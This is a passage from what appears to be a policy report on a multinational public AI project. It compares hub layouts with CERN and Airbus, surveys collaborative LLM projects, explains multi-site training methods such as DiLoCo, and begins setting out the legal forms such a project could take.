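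Members might not find hosting a compute hub very attractive. A data centre that costs billions may employ only a few hundred people once it is running, while nearly all of the project's 3,000 staff would live in the talent hub. Juijn and colleagues reply that everyone would benefit from the open research, the datasets and remote access to the models. Users would, but governments would also have to explain to voters why the best-paid jobs are in another country.

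European governments do sometimes help pay for a computer in another country in return for a share of its computing time. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*, reports that EuroHPC and six countries will together pay for LUMI-AI, a €388 million machine in Finland, and the countries will share its computing time. The whole machine, though, costs about 1% of what the Centre for Future Generations asks for.

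Abecassis and colleagues propose a "semi-distributed" layout but specify only that it should have fewer core facilities than member states, so that each facility has a critical mass of talent. More countries would get research jobs than under Juijn and colleagues' plan. Members could also specialise in what they already do well, perhaps chip design in one country and evaluation in another. But each facility would need enough good people to attract others, and recruiting even one such group is hard. With ten members and three facilities, seven members would still have no facility.

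A network of national centres with a small coordinating office satisfies everyone at first. The EU's AI Factories come closest to this model. Each Factory works with nearby universities and companies, and an Antenna gives a country without an AI supercomputer remote access to the one at a partner Factory. EuroHPC JU is building a federation platform so that users can reach the machines through a single access point. The platform makes it easier to share time on separate computers, but it doesn't combine them into one.

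The Centre for Future Generations considers the Factories too small and scattered for frontier AI, and says they lack a common research strategy. Computing investment was capped at €400 million per Factory, enough for about 5,000 superchips, when OpenAI was building clusters of more than 100,000. These are fair objections to the Factories as a frontier project, but frontier AI was never their main purpose. A Slovenian company that wants help with its first AI product may well prefer a nearby office to a distant campus with the best researchers in Europe.

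### Two research tracks

The Centre for Future Generations' 2025 plan divides research into two tracks with different kinds of teams. The aim is to give more countries a share of the work without breaking up the core.

One track consists of programmes spread across partner institutions, as at ARPA. A Programme Director proposes an ambitious problem, such as seeing what happens inside a neural network, and spends three months refining the plan. The director then defends it before the organisation's leaders and independent experts. If they approve, the director can award grants to universities, companies and laboratories in different countries. Outside reviewers assess the work at agreed points. Partners stay where they are and use the compute hubs remotely.

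The other track consists of in-house teams at a central facility. The Centre takes this idea from focused research organisations, which hire a full-time team to solve one well-defined problem. It would use these teams when the same people have to work together for years, as they do to scale up a large model, and when the results could be dangerous. Research on automated cybersecurity, for instance, could also help attackers. The most sensitive programmes would nearly always be in-house, while harmless ones could go on either track.

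This is probably the best available way to meet members' wish for local benefit, because a country without a building can still have funded research groups. But it doesn't guarantee every country a share. If directors pick the strongest partners, much of the money will go to places that already have good universities, and members that get little may ask for quotas. The security rule also depends on predicting which research will turn out to be sensitive. If an open programme at a dozen universities unexpectedly finds a better way to train models, the groups there will still know the method after the work moves in-house.

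Dividing the work in this way also adds to the cost, because the Centre would hire "systems engineers" to follow all the programmes, connect researchers who need each other's results and look for practical uses. The proposal cites DARPA, as ARPA is now called, which spent 7–9% of its research budget on such staff in 2017.

### How CERN spreads its own work

CERN's accelerators are in one place, but most of the scientists who use them are employed elsewhere. CERN has fewer than 3,000 staff and more than 12,000 users from universities and institutes around the world. These scientists form a separate collaboration for each large detector. ATLAS, one of the biggest, has about 6,000 members from some 40 countries. Their institutes built parts of the detector at home, shipped them to Geneva and assembled them in a cavern about 100 metres underground. Members can now analyse the data from their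 own universities.

Collisions in the Large Hadron Collider produce more data than CERN could afford to process alone. CERN and its partners therefore set up the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid, which connects about 170 computing centres in more than 40 countries. Tier 0, at CERN, keeps the original recordings, does the first round of processing and provides about a fifth of the computing power. It sends copies to about 14 large national centres in Tier 1, which store them and process them again when the software improves. About 150 smaller centres in Tier 2, mostly at universities, run simulations and analyses. Individual institutes add small clusters, known as Tier 3.

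The grid solved a financial problem too, since governments were more willing to pay for computers at home than to send the same money to Geneva. A CERN for AI could use the same arrangement for cleaning text, generating practice problems, running evaluations and answering users' questions. Like particle physics, these tasks all break down into many small jobs that don't depend on each other. A computer in Taipei can analyse one collision without needing the results from a computer in Bologna that is analysing another.

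A large training run is harder to distribute because every chip needs the combined results of the others before it can take the next step. Spreading the run over 170 university centres would leave the chips idle most of the time. In this respect a training run is like the accelerator, which CERN has never tried to distribute.

Rivalry between the detector teams is also worth copying. ATLAS and a second collaboration, CMS, searched for the Higgs boson separately, with different equipment, and announced matching results on the same day in July 2012. An AI project could ask two teams in different countries to test a model for dangerous abilities without seeing each other's findings. If the teams disagreed, the members would have a good reason to delay the model's release.

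### What Airbus teaches

The detector teams could divide their work by component because each part had an agreed size and place. Aircraft makers divide work in a similar way. In the late 1960s, European governments worried that their separate aircraft industries could not compete with Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, so they supported a joint manufacturer, Airbus. Over time, France specialised in avionics and final assembly, Germany in fuselages, Britain in wings and Spain in tail sections.

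*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Public AI Company" on this model for countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and Switzerland. Each country would contribute an existing company or public laboratory. The shared company would pool computers and expertise, do the most expensive part of training, and sell one product under one brand through a single API (the connection through which other software uses a model). The national organisations would adapt the model to local languages and culture, run it in local data centres and deal with the public.

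This division matches the functions fairly well, because it centralises the large training run and distributes the service. Airbus divides its work by component, so a British factory can build wings to a specification. Partners in an AI project can't train parts of a neural network separately and then join them, because every weight adjusts to all the others during training. They have to divide the work by stage instead. Tan and colleagues suggest that members could specialise in training, evaluation, adaptation or service as their strengths become clear. A delay at one stage would then hold up the next.

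Airbus has had trouble dividing its work, even though building aircraft is easier to split up than developing AI. In 2006, cables made in Hamburg for the A380, its largest aircraft, didn't fit when they reached Toulouse, partly because the German and French engineers used different versions of the same design software. The problem helped delay the aircraft by about two years and cost Airbus's parent company billions of euros. Until 2001, the Airbus partners were both its owners and its suppliers, so each had a reason to charge a high price for its parts. Airbus became more centralised when they then merged into a single company, though its factories are still in several countries.

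Tan and colleagues draw similar conclusions. They would begin with four laboratories rather than twenty, allow no permanent national quotas, and plan in advance how to close the company if it failed. They also suggest a three-month trial with two laboratories, ten people and about $150,000 of computing time. The trial would show whether the laboratories could work together and whether anyone wanted the product, but not whether they could reach the frontier. For the same reason, the company would start by building demand for existing open models.

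Tan and colleagues also concede that aircraft and AI are sold differently. Airbus sold to a small number of airlines, many of which governments could influence. An aircraft design sells for decades, while an AI company releases something new every few months to millions of users who can switch easily. Airbus survived a slow start in the 1970s, but an AI company that took as long would have nothing competitive to sell.

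### What many-partner projects have delivered

Several groups have built, or are building, large language models with many partners and public computers. Developers usually describe a model's size by its number of parameters, which here means its weights.

| Project | Partners | Computers | Result or plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | Over 1,000 researchers from more than 250 institutions | One French supercomputer | 176 billion parameters; roughly level with the original GPT-3 in English |
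| OpenEuroLLM (from 2025) | 20 universities, companies and computing centres | Several EuroHPC machines | Small reference models in 2025; first large models planned for mid-2026 |
| Apertus (2025) | Two universities and a national computing centre | One Swiss supercomputer | 70 billion parameters; similar to Meta's Llama 3.1 on general language tests |
| EUROPA (chosen 2026) | An Italian company and two German institutes | A share of EuroHPC's machines | About 500 billion parameters, planned for 2027 |

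BigScience, a year-long research workshop organised by the company Hugging Face, produced the language model BLOOM, which covered 46 human languages. Volunteers helped choose texts in languages they knew. The engineering was much less spread out. About half a dozen full-time Hugging Face employees and some outside specialists ran the training on 384 chips of the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris, using computing time worth about €3 million. The final run took 117 days in 2022.

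The workshop delivered what it had promised and published the weights, but BLOOM was behind the best models when it came out. In English it did about as well as the original GPT-3, which OpenAI had released two years earlier, and worse than OpenAI's newer models. Its design had also aged, because less than three weeks after the training run started, DeepMind published evidence that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text.

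OpenEuroLLM started in February 2025 with 20 partners, led by Charles University in Prague, and a budget of €37.4 million. Most of its computing comes through EuroHPC and is not included in that budget. In its first year it helped publish several dozen reference models with about two billion parameters each, which are useful for comparing languages and datasets but far from the frontier. It planned to have its first large models in mid-2026 and the final ones in 2028. Tan and colleagues doubt that such consortia can compete, because the partners pursue separate research agendas with limited funding and have little reason to make a product that people want. They still name OpenEuroLLM as a possible launch partner for their own company.

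Apertus came from a much smaller group: the technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in Lugano. In July 2025 they announced the model for release in late summer, and they released it on 2 September, the month after OpenAI released GPT-5. The training data covered more than 1,000 languages, and the team published its methods and data sources along with the weights. On general language tests, Apertus was about level with Llama 3.1, which Meta had released 14 months earlier, but it was weaker at mathematics and programming.

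Budgets explain more of the difference in quality between these models than the number of partners does. The larger version of Apertus took about six million chip-hours to train. At $2 an hour, that is roughly $12 million, or a fortieth of the estimated cost of Grok 4, which came out the same summer. No arrangement of partners could have made up for that gap. These projects show that public institutions can train a large model competently and sometimes on time. Nobody has yet given a group of several countries a frontier budget, so we don't know whether one could do the same at the frontier.

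EUROPA will be a somewhat bigger test. In February, the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced a competition to fund a single project. Entrants had to propose a model with more than 400 billion parameters, according to *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* (Pala, 2026). Four months later, the Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) named a group led by the Italian company Domyn. The group will build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages. Its other members are two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer Society, and the model is planned to have about 500 billion parameters, according to *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign press reports.

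The winner may use up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year. EuroHPC's four largest machines in service by 2025 are together very roughly equivalent to 40,000 H100s, so 2.5% would be about 1,000 H100s, or nearly nine million chip-hours. That is about one and a half times what Apertus used, and would cost less than $20 million at $2 an hour, compared with more than $1 billion for the leading training run of 2026. Newer EuroHPC machines would increase the computing available, and Domyn may add computers of its own. The model's design also saves computing, because it uses only some parts of the network for each word. EUROPA could still be the best open model for Maltese or Estonian, but it is unlikely to match the leading American models in general ability.

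In October 2026 Domyn released Domyn Edge, a much smaller model with four billion parameters, which it had trained on Italy's Leonardo supercomputer. Its chief executive, Uljan Sharka, told reporters that Europe had the technical resources but needed more investment and had to persuade its companies to use European systems. In *Sovereign Compute*, aicentral worries that the whole strategy now depends on one consortium, with no fallback if it fails. The risk is real, but dividing 2.5% between two winners would have left each with less computing than Apertus had.

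### Running experiments on six supercomputers

The daily work of a multi-site project mostly involves smaller matters than treaties and budgets. Hunter and Lessig's *Running EU-wide Deep Learning projects for Weather* describes this work at WeatherGenerator, a European project to build a general AI model of the weather. Ten research groups share six supercomputers, and each group is allowed to use only some of them. Each machine holds only some of the data, because the full collection exceeds a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) and storing six copies would be too expensive. Only some of the machines allow internet connections.

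The groups centralise almost everything except the largest datasets and the computing. They keep one set of code, one public list of tasks and one set of instructions. Each supercomputer has an agreed short name, which a shared program uses to load the right settings, so researchers don't have to rewrite their code for every machine. Researchers can experiment privately on one computer until they are satisfied, then use a single command to send the model, its measurements and its records to central storage, where the other groups can find them.

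Teams with members from different institutions meet briefly online every day and plan their tasks together once a week. Hunter and Lessig admit that the project still depends heavily on individuals, so work can stall when the only person who could review it is away. A company could more easily assign someone else.

When large experiments filled one supercomputer, the team moved its other training runs to a different machine without changing the code. It can also run the same code on two machines to check that they perform similarly, which can reveal the sort of mismatch that Airbus discovered only when the cables reached Toulouse.

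Some of the remaining problems are mundane. GitHub, the website where the groups share their code, would have charged large fees to register every participant, so each team has one registered contact. The teams also had trouble finding a shared document editor that was hosted in the EU and didn't destroy files when somebody used it on a high-speed train. Hunter and Lessig say the common system has made the teams more productive, though they give no measurements.

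A frontier project could copy most of these habits but would have to change the security. WeatherGenerator's supercomputers have no common system for managing passwords and access keys, so the team keeps them in carefully checked configuration files. That may be acceptable for a weather model with open code, but at a frontier project, a foreign intelligence service that obtained those files could use the keys to try to steal the model's weights.

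## How one model is trained across several data centres

The groups in WeatherGenerator spread separate experiments over six supercomputers. Training a single model on several machines at once is harder, because each machine updates its own copy of the weights during training, and the copies have to stay identical or nearly so. The slowdown depends on how much data the sites exchange, how often they exchange it and how fast their links are.

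### One step of ordinary training

Developers normally divide a large run by data. In data-parallel training, every site has a complete copy of the model and learns from different text. Each step goes as follows:

1. The training software takes a batch of text and gives each site a share.
2. From its share, each site calculates a correction for every weight in its copy of the model. Engineers call the full list of corrections a gradient.
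3. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every site applies the same averaged correction, so the copies are identical again and the next step can begin.

Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one computer had processed the whole batch. But no site can begin the next step until all of them have finished the last one. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, points out that one slow or failed device holds up the entire run.

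Inside each site, engineers also split the model, since a large model doesn't fit on one chip. Chips that share a model exchange data many times within a single training step, over very fast local connections, so it makes sense to split the model only within a site and split the training data between sites.

A gradient contains one number for every weight, so it is about as big as the model. An efficient way to average gradients is to arrange the sites in a ring. With n sites, each cuts its gradient into n equal pieces. The pieces travel round the ring, and each site adds its own numbers to a piece before passing it on. After n − 1 transfers, every site holds the finished total for one piece. Another n − 1 transfers bring all the finished pieces to everybody. Each piece is 1/n of the gradient, which gives the time that each site spends sending data:

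**transfer time = 2(n − 1)/n × bytes ÷ bandwidth**

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, use the same formula and add a small delay for the signal's travel time. The number of sites has a limited effect, because the first factor is 1 for two sites and stays below 2 however many sites join.

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, has a gradient of 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Two sites with a link of 400 gigabits per second would need 40 seconds to exchange it. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, took about 235,000 steps to train, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Over that many steps, 40-second exchanges alone would take 109 days.

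The table shows what different remedies would do for the trillion-parameter model, if the computing in each step takes 20 seconds. (Charles and colleagues assume that time for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size.)

| Arrangement between two sites | Exchange time per step | Share of time the chips wait |
|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second, exchange after every step | 40 seconds | 67% |
| A link ten times as fast | 4 seconds | 17% |
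| The original link, exchange every 100 steps | 0.4 seconds on average | 2% |
| The same, with each number cut from 16 bits to 4 | 0.1 seconds on average | 0.5% |

Developers can use a faster link between data centres without changing the training method. If the data centres instead exchange updates less often, the model learns differently, so developers have to check that the finished model is still as good.

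### A few large sites with fast links

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two developments that people often confuse. Large companies are linking a few of their own clusters, while online communities are training models on many small computers over the internet. A CERN for AI with a handful of compute hubs would be much closer to the large companies' setup.

Fast links between a few large sites are affordable. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run that needs 10 gigawatts, more than the largest American power plant can supply. It places data centres near 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States and connects them with 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and the sites exchange gradients after every batch, which takes about five seconds to process.

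Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for each exchange, so that training takes at most 5% longer. A signal takes only 24 milliseconds to cover the whole 4,800 kilometres, so the amount of data is a bigger problem than distance. Neighbouring sites need a connection of 6 petabits (6,000 trillion bits) per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic. Epoch AI still estimates that the fibre and switches would cost only about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centres.

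By the same method, each of the five compute hubs that Juijn and colleagues consider for Europe would send 1.6 times the size of the gradient, or about 26 trillion bits for a trillion-parameter model. To do that in a quarter of a second, each link would need roughly 100 terabits per second, which two or three pairs of optical fibres could carry at the speeds Epoch AI assumes. At Epoch AI's American price of $53,000 per kilometre for laying cable, a 1,000-kilometre link would cost about $53 million plus equipment, which is small compared with a budget of €31.5 billion. The hubs could therefore probably use ordinary data-parallel training with no loss of quality, provided they had the fibre.

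Companies already train across sites in this way. Thomas Kurian of Google said that Gemini was "trained across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites" (quoted in Lockwood, *Multicluster training*). Google put one copy of the model on each group of 4,096 chips and kept all the copies synchronised, including those in different data centres. According to Epoch AI, Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a similar method on a model with 340 billion parameters, using two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft plans a network for training across its sites in different regions. Nvidia calls the practice "scale-across", and Lockwood considers Nvidia's work on the necessary software a strong sign that the technique is becoming mainstream.

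These examples are good evidence that training across sites can work over fast links, but they provide little evidence about methods that exchange data less often, because the Google and Nvidia runs did not depend on those methods. Each company also had a single management that chose the chips, software and network at every site, an advantage that a group of governments would lack.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large campus while they can get enough power for it. Each link between sites is another thing that can fail. Saving the state of a run and restarting it become more complicated, and builders need permits from several authorities. A future training method might also need much more communication, which only a single site could provide. Companies accept these problems mainly to get electricity. A public project has a second reason to use several sites, because its members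 want sites of their own.

### How DiLoCo works

Sites that can't get enough bandwidth can exchange data less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described the method that most later researchers have built on. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication training, and the method works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same shared weights, θ.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps on its own data, using a standard training method. Site i ends up with its own weights, θᵢ.
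3. Each site calculates how far it has moved from the shared model: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The sites average the differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) ÷ n.
5. An "outer" update changes the shared weights. It first updates a running record of past differences, v ← 0.9v + Δ, and then the weights themselves, θ ← θ − η(Δ + 0.9v). The number η sets the size of the change.
6. Every site replaces its weights with the new θ and starts again.

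DiLoCo differs from simply averaging the sites' models in its outer update. Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and, after H steps, one site has moved it to 0.90 and another to 0.94. The average difference is 0.08, and plain averaging would reduce the weight by that amount. With η at 0.4, DiLoCo reduces it by only 0.061 in the first round. If the average difference is 0.08 again in the next two rounds, the reductions grow to 0.087 and 0.110. The method thus takes larger steps when the sites keep moving a weight in the same direction, while differences in opposite directions cancel out. Plain averaging did clearly worse in Douillard and colleagues' experiments.

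In the main DiLoCo experiment, eight groups of chips trained a model with 150 million parameters and exchanged results every 500 steps. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower means the model predicts text better), against 15.30 for data-parallel training with the same amount of data and computing, and it exchanged data 500 times less often. A run that processed the same data in eight times as many small steps scored better than both, at 14.72, but took eight times as long.

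When the groups exchanged results every 1,000 steps instead of every 50, perplexity rose by only 2.9%. But the largest model in these experiments had 400 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. Most of the runs also started from a model that had already had some ordinary training, though a run that used DiLoCo from the beginning was only about 0.1 worse in perplexity.

### Smaller exchanges and larger models

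DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but not the size of each exchange. In the trillion-parameter example, the sites would train for about half an hour and then stop for 40 seconds while they sent the whole 2 terabytes. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes:

- The sites exchange a few layers of the network at a time, on a rota, so the traffic is spread out.
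- They keep training while the data travels, then blend the result into weights that have changed slightly in the meantime.
- They send each difference as a four-bit number, although they still add the numbers up at full precision.

The team tested this on models of up to 4 billion parameters, with two copies of the model training in parallel. In the most realistic test, the team trained a model with one billion parameters on up to 250 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The two copies exchanged 11 terabytes in the streaming version and more than 4,400 terabytes, about 400 times as much, in the data-parallel version. The resulting models were equally good at predicting text. The streaming version did slightly better on two tests of common-sense reasoning but slightly worse on a set of school science questions, scoring 42% against the data-parallel version's 44%. The team estimates that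 a link of one gigabit per second would lengthen the data-parallel run from under 7 hours to 1,097 hours, and the streaming run to less than 9 hours.

The three changes seem to depend on each other. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to use the overlap without the rota on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training broke down after about 900 steps, or about 500 with the settings from the streaming paper. Exchanging only part of the model at a time, as the rota does, probably keeps training stable. An engineer can't assume that techniques tested together will work separately, or the reverse.

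Rare exchanges might harm larger models more than smaller ones. To find out, Charles and colleagues trained hundreds of models of different sizes and fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict the results of large runs from small ones. They then tested these formulas on models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. The table shows how DiLoCo's prediction error compared with that of data-parallel training when the copies exchanged results every 30 steps. A plus sign means DiLoCo was worse.

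| Parameters | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, which helps a project that wants to train a large one. With two copies it disappears, but with four it stays at about 0.3% from 2.4 billion to 10 billion parameters, so it may not vanish at larger sizes. Better tuning might reduce it, since the team predicted the best settings for the 10-billion-parameter model instead of searching for them. By the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted for ordinary training, making up for a 0.3% gap would take roughly 6% more computing. If that held at the frontier, it would add about $70 million to the cost of the leading run of 2026.

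Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo also works well with much larger batches than ordinary training, in which a batch eventually becomes so large that adding text barely improves the correction. That limits how many chips can usefully share a step. With DiLoCo, a project could use more chips at once and finish sooner.

The study also simulated the network bandwidth needed to train very large models. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, data-parallel training needs 324 gigabits per second to keep the chips working half the time, while DiLoCo with exchanges every 100 steps needs 4.3 gigabits per second. Keeping the chips working 95% of the time takes 687 and 72 gigabits per second respectively. A well-connected research centre could provide 72 gigabits per second. However, these figures are simulated, and the study did not train a model of that size.

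### Many small sites

Training a big model over ordinary internet connections is much harder. Epoch AI calculates that at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, the data exchanges in ordinary data-parallel training of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years.

In 2024, the American company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on clusters in several countries. It used DiLoCo, with the clusters exchanging results as eight-bit numbers every 100 steps. The clusters alternated between about 38 minutes of training and 7 minutes of exchanging results, so the chips were working about 84% of the time. That is respectable for a run over the internet, and streaming could have avoided much of the wait. Epoch AI judges the model to be similar in quality to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small Chinese model of the same period that took about as much computing.

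At the end of 2025, the largest models trained over the internet had used only about a thousandth as much computing as the biggest company models, such as Grok 4. Covenant AI was then training a 72-billion-parameter model through its Templar network, the largest active network Epoch AI had found. Templar's effective speed was about 1/300 that of a frontier data centre.

The computing used in training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks the techniques could work at that scale but doubts that volunteers and small companies can collect enough chips this decade. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have trained a model of GPT-4's generation in about 100 days.

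The model's quality also falls as the number of sites rises. Epoch AI estimates from the data of Charles and colleagues that going from one copy of the model to eight has the same effect on quality as losing a third of the computing. Naively extending the trend to 10,000 copies suggests that such a run would need six times as much computing as a centralised one. The penalty would be very small with two or three large hubs.

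Memory is another limit, because DiLoCo requires every site to hold the whole model and the extra numbers that training software keeps about each weight. Together these typically take 12 bytes per parameter. For a trillion parameters that comes to 12 terabytes, the memory of 150 H100 chips, before the site has processed any text. Companies such as Pluralis Research avoid this by splitting the model itself among small computers, which then have to exchange intermediate results constantly. Pluralis has trained models with about 8 billion parameters this way.

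### Europe's supercomputers and federated learning

Europe's public supercomputers lie somewhere between a company's campuses and a volunteer network. Ciccone (2025) lists seven of them, from JUPITER in Germany to Jean Zay in France, with about 71,000 AI chips in total, and asks whether developers could combine them. Adjusted for the older and slower models among them, the chips are very roughly equivalent to 55,000 H100s. Using all seven machines for nothing else for 100 days would provide computing worth about $260 million at $2 per H100-hour, less than a quarter of the estimated cost of the leading training run of 2026. It would also displace the machines' weather and physics users, who would presumably object.

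A project called xFFL, for Cross-Facility Federated Learning, has tried the idea on a small scale. Federated learning, from which DiLoCo grew, keeps each site's data where it is. Researchers trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on two supercomputers, Leonardo in Italy and Karolina in the Czech Republic. *Cross-Facility Federated Learning* reports that the added computing power fully made up for the extra work of using two facilities. HPC4AI, the University of Turin's computing laboratory, believes this was the first experimental attempt to train a general-purpose model across supercomputers this way.

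This demonstration is useful, but the test is fairly easy because two machines together ought to beat either one alone. A government deciding where to build would want to know how two machines compare with one machine as large as both combined, a comparison Charles and colleagues made in their experiments.

EuroHPC JU later gave xFFL 32,000 node-hours on the Spanish supercomputer MareNostrum 5 for the year from November 2024, according to EuroHPC JU's *Cross-Facility Federated Learning*. Each node has four H100s, so the award came to 128,000 chip-hours, equivalent to running the machine's entire AI section for a little over a day. Training Apertus took almost fifty times as many chip-hours.

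The collaboration between GENCI and Bristol is at an earlier stage. The University of Bristol announced that the two would jointly assess federated and distributed learning, AI agents, cheaper methods and hardware trends. They also plan staff and student exchanges, hackathons and seminars. Bristol runs Isambard-AI, which has more than 5,000 chips and ranked eleventh among the world's fastest supercomputers, so the partners have suitable machines, but the announcement does not include a joint training run. Similarly, *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) sets out a plan for institutions to train models together on underused chips.

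How well federated learning would work for governments depends partly on how much their data differ. *DiLoCo* reports about equally good results whether each group of chips had a different kind of text or a random share of all the text. However, all the text came from one collection of web pages, and national archives in different languages would differ far more. Federated learning also doesn't guarantee privacy, because a model can memorise parts of its training data, and outsiders can sometimes extract them from the weights.

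### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread

After a model has learned from existing text, developers improve it with reinforcement learning. For example, many copies of the model attempt the same mathematics problem, and a program scores the answers. The training software then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely.

The copies don't need to exchange anything while they generate their attempts, and they send back little data. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes, so a million attempts would be 40 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit link can carry in about half a minute. A full gradient for a trillion-parameter model would take almost half an hour over the same link.

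The generating sites need new weights from time to time, which are as large as a gradient, but they can keep producing attempts with the old weights while the new ones arrive. Epoch AI says developers often use weights that are two to five updates old. If an update took ten minutes, a site with a 10-gigabit link would be about three updates behind, which is within that range.

Prime Intellect used this approach in 2025 for INTELLECT-2, which improved an existing model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 nodes contributed, and the ones that generated attempts used four times as much computing as those that updated the weights. This ratio was partly deliberate, because the developers discarded groups of attempts that the model could not learn from. Although the company specialises in distributed training, it went back to a single location for its next and larger model, INTELLECT-3, so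 it evidently still saw advantages in having its chips together.

A shared project could use this difference between the two kinds of training by having its main hubs update the weights while national centres generate attempts or write practice problems. Each centre would need enough memory to hold a complete working copy of the model, which for a trillion parameters means at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Almost any member could realistically buy these, but every centre would then hold weights that someone could steal.

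A multi-site project becomes easier to run as reinforcement learning takes up more of the total computing. Epoch AI expects a very large future project to use much of its computing for reinforcement learning attempts and synthetic data. If developers found a better method that required constant communication, single campuses would regain the advantage.

### Slow chips and failed sites

If countries contribute their existing computers, the sites will have different chips. JUPITER has recent Nvidia chips, Leonardo has older Nvidia chips, and LUMI in Finland has AMD chips. If every site gets the same amount of work, the faster sites have to wait for the slower ones. Giving slower sites less work helps, but speeds still vary from hour to hour.

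Failures are also routine in a large enough run. If each chip fails once a year on average, a run on 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. Under data-parallel training, each failure can stop the whole run until the software removes the broken part and rearranges the rest.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team led by Douillard, Rush, Donchev and Charles, deals with both problems by no longer requiring the sites to stay synchronised. A central program collects changes to the weights from whichever groups of chips are ready. It waits briefly for slower groups, gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, and sends out the new shared weights. A group that has failed is left out of that round and catches up when it returns.

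The brief wait turned out to be important. The team trained a model with 2 billion parameters on eight groups of chips of two different generations, the slowest of which was 18% behind the fastest, and added some further variation in speed:

| Rule for combining results | Time spent on useful work | Average score on text tests | Average score on image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight groups | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
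| Go ahead as soon as one is ready | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Go ahead after a short wait | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Not waiting kept the chips busy but produced a much worse model, while a short wait came close to the best result on both measures. However, an 18% difference in speed is small compared with the gap between an A100 in Leonardo and an H100, which is about three times as fast. The experiment also didn't combine chips from two manufacturers that need different software.

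In another experiment, the team trained a 5-billion-parameter model by each of two methods while simulating the failures of a 1.2-million-chip machine. Data-parallel training did useful work 58% of the time, even with software that works around broken parts, compared with 88% for the decoupled method. The two models scored almost the same. However, the real machine had only about 1,200 chips.

Using eight equal groups also makes failures look less harmful than they would be for a few governments. Losing one of eight groups removes an eighth of the run's computing, while a power failure at one of three national hubs removes a third, and perhaps the only copy of that country's private data. The other hubs could continue, which is an advantage over ordinary training, but the model might be noticeably weaker in that country's language.

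### Scales that nobody has tested

In the published comparisons with ordinary training, the largest models had about 10 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues' 10-billion-parameter run used roughly a forty-thousandth of the computing that Epoch AI's figures imply for Grok 4. To predict results at Grok 4's scale, their formulas would have to hold over that whole range, but they had tested the formulas only up to a model about four times the size of the largest one used to fit them. Problems that are rare or invisible in small models, such as sudden instability late in a run, can be very expensive in large ones.

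Ordinary data-parallel training over fast fibre is the safer choice for a project's largest run, because companies have already used it for frontier models and it doesn't change the mathematics of training. Low-communication training is more useful as a fallback when members can't get the fibre, or when their machines are too different to keep synchronised. Douillard and colleagues started most of their DiLoCo experiments from a partly trained model, so a project could probably begin with ordinary training and switch to DiLoCo if a cable failed, though it would be wise to practise the switch first.

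Before deciding where to build, members could also test the method by training the same 70-billion-parameter model twice, once at a single site and once across three or four countries with different chips. With 1.4 trillion tokens, each run would take about 400,000 H100-hours and cost less than $1 million at $2 an hour. Each run would use several hundred times less computing than Grok 4, but about fifty times more than Charles and colleagues' largest run, and the test would use the members' own machines and cables.

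## Who decides: legal form, membership and votes

Countries that train a model together need a body that can sign contracts, hire engineers, approve the next training run and pay if something goes wrong. The legal form they choose for this body affects how easily a member can leave.

### Four legal forms

The table shows the usual terms of four forms that a shared AI project could take. The founders can change many of these terms if they agree to.

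| Legal form | Time to set up | Who pays its debts | Hiring and buying | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation, like CERN | Two to five years | The organisation, with members covering deficits | Its own rules | At CERN, at the end of the financial year after notice |
| EU joint undertaking, like EuroHPC | About ten months | The undertaking; members normally risk only their contributions | Usually EU staff and procurement rules | Usually at six months' notice |
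| Company owned by states | Weeks to register, but months or years to agree on terms | The company; owners risk only their investment | Its own pay scales, though public procurement law may apply | By selling the shares, if the other owners allow it |
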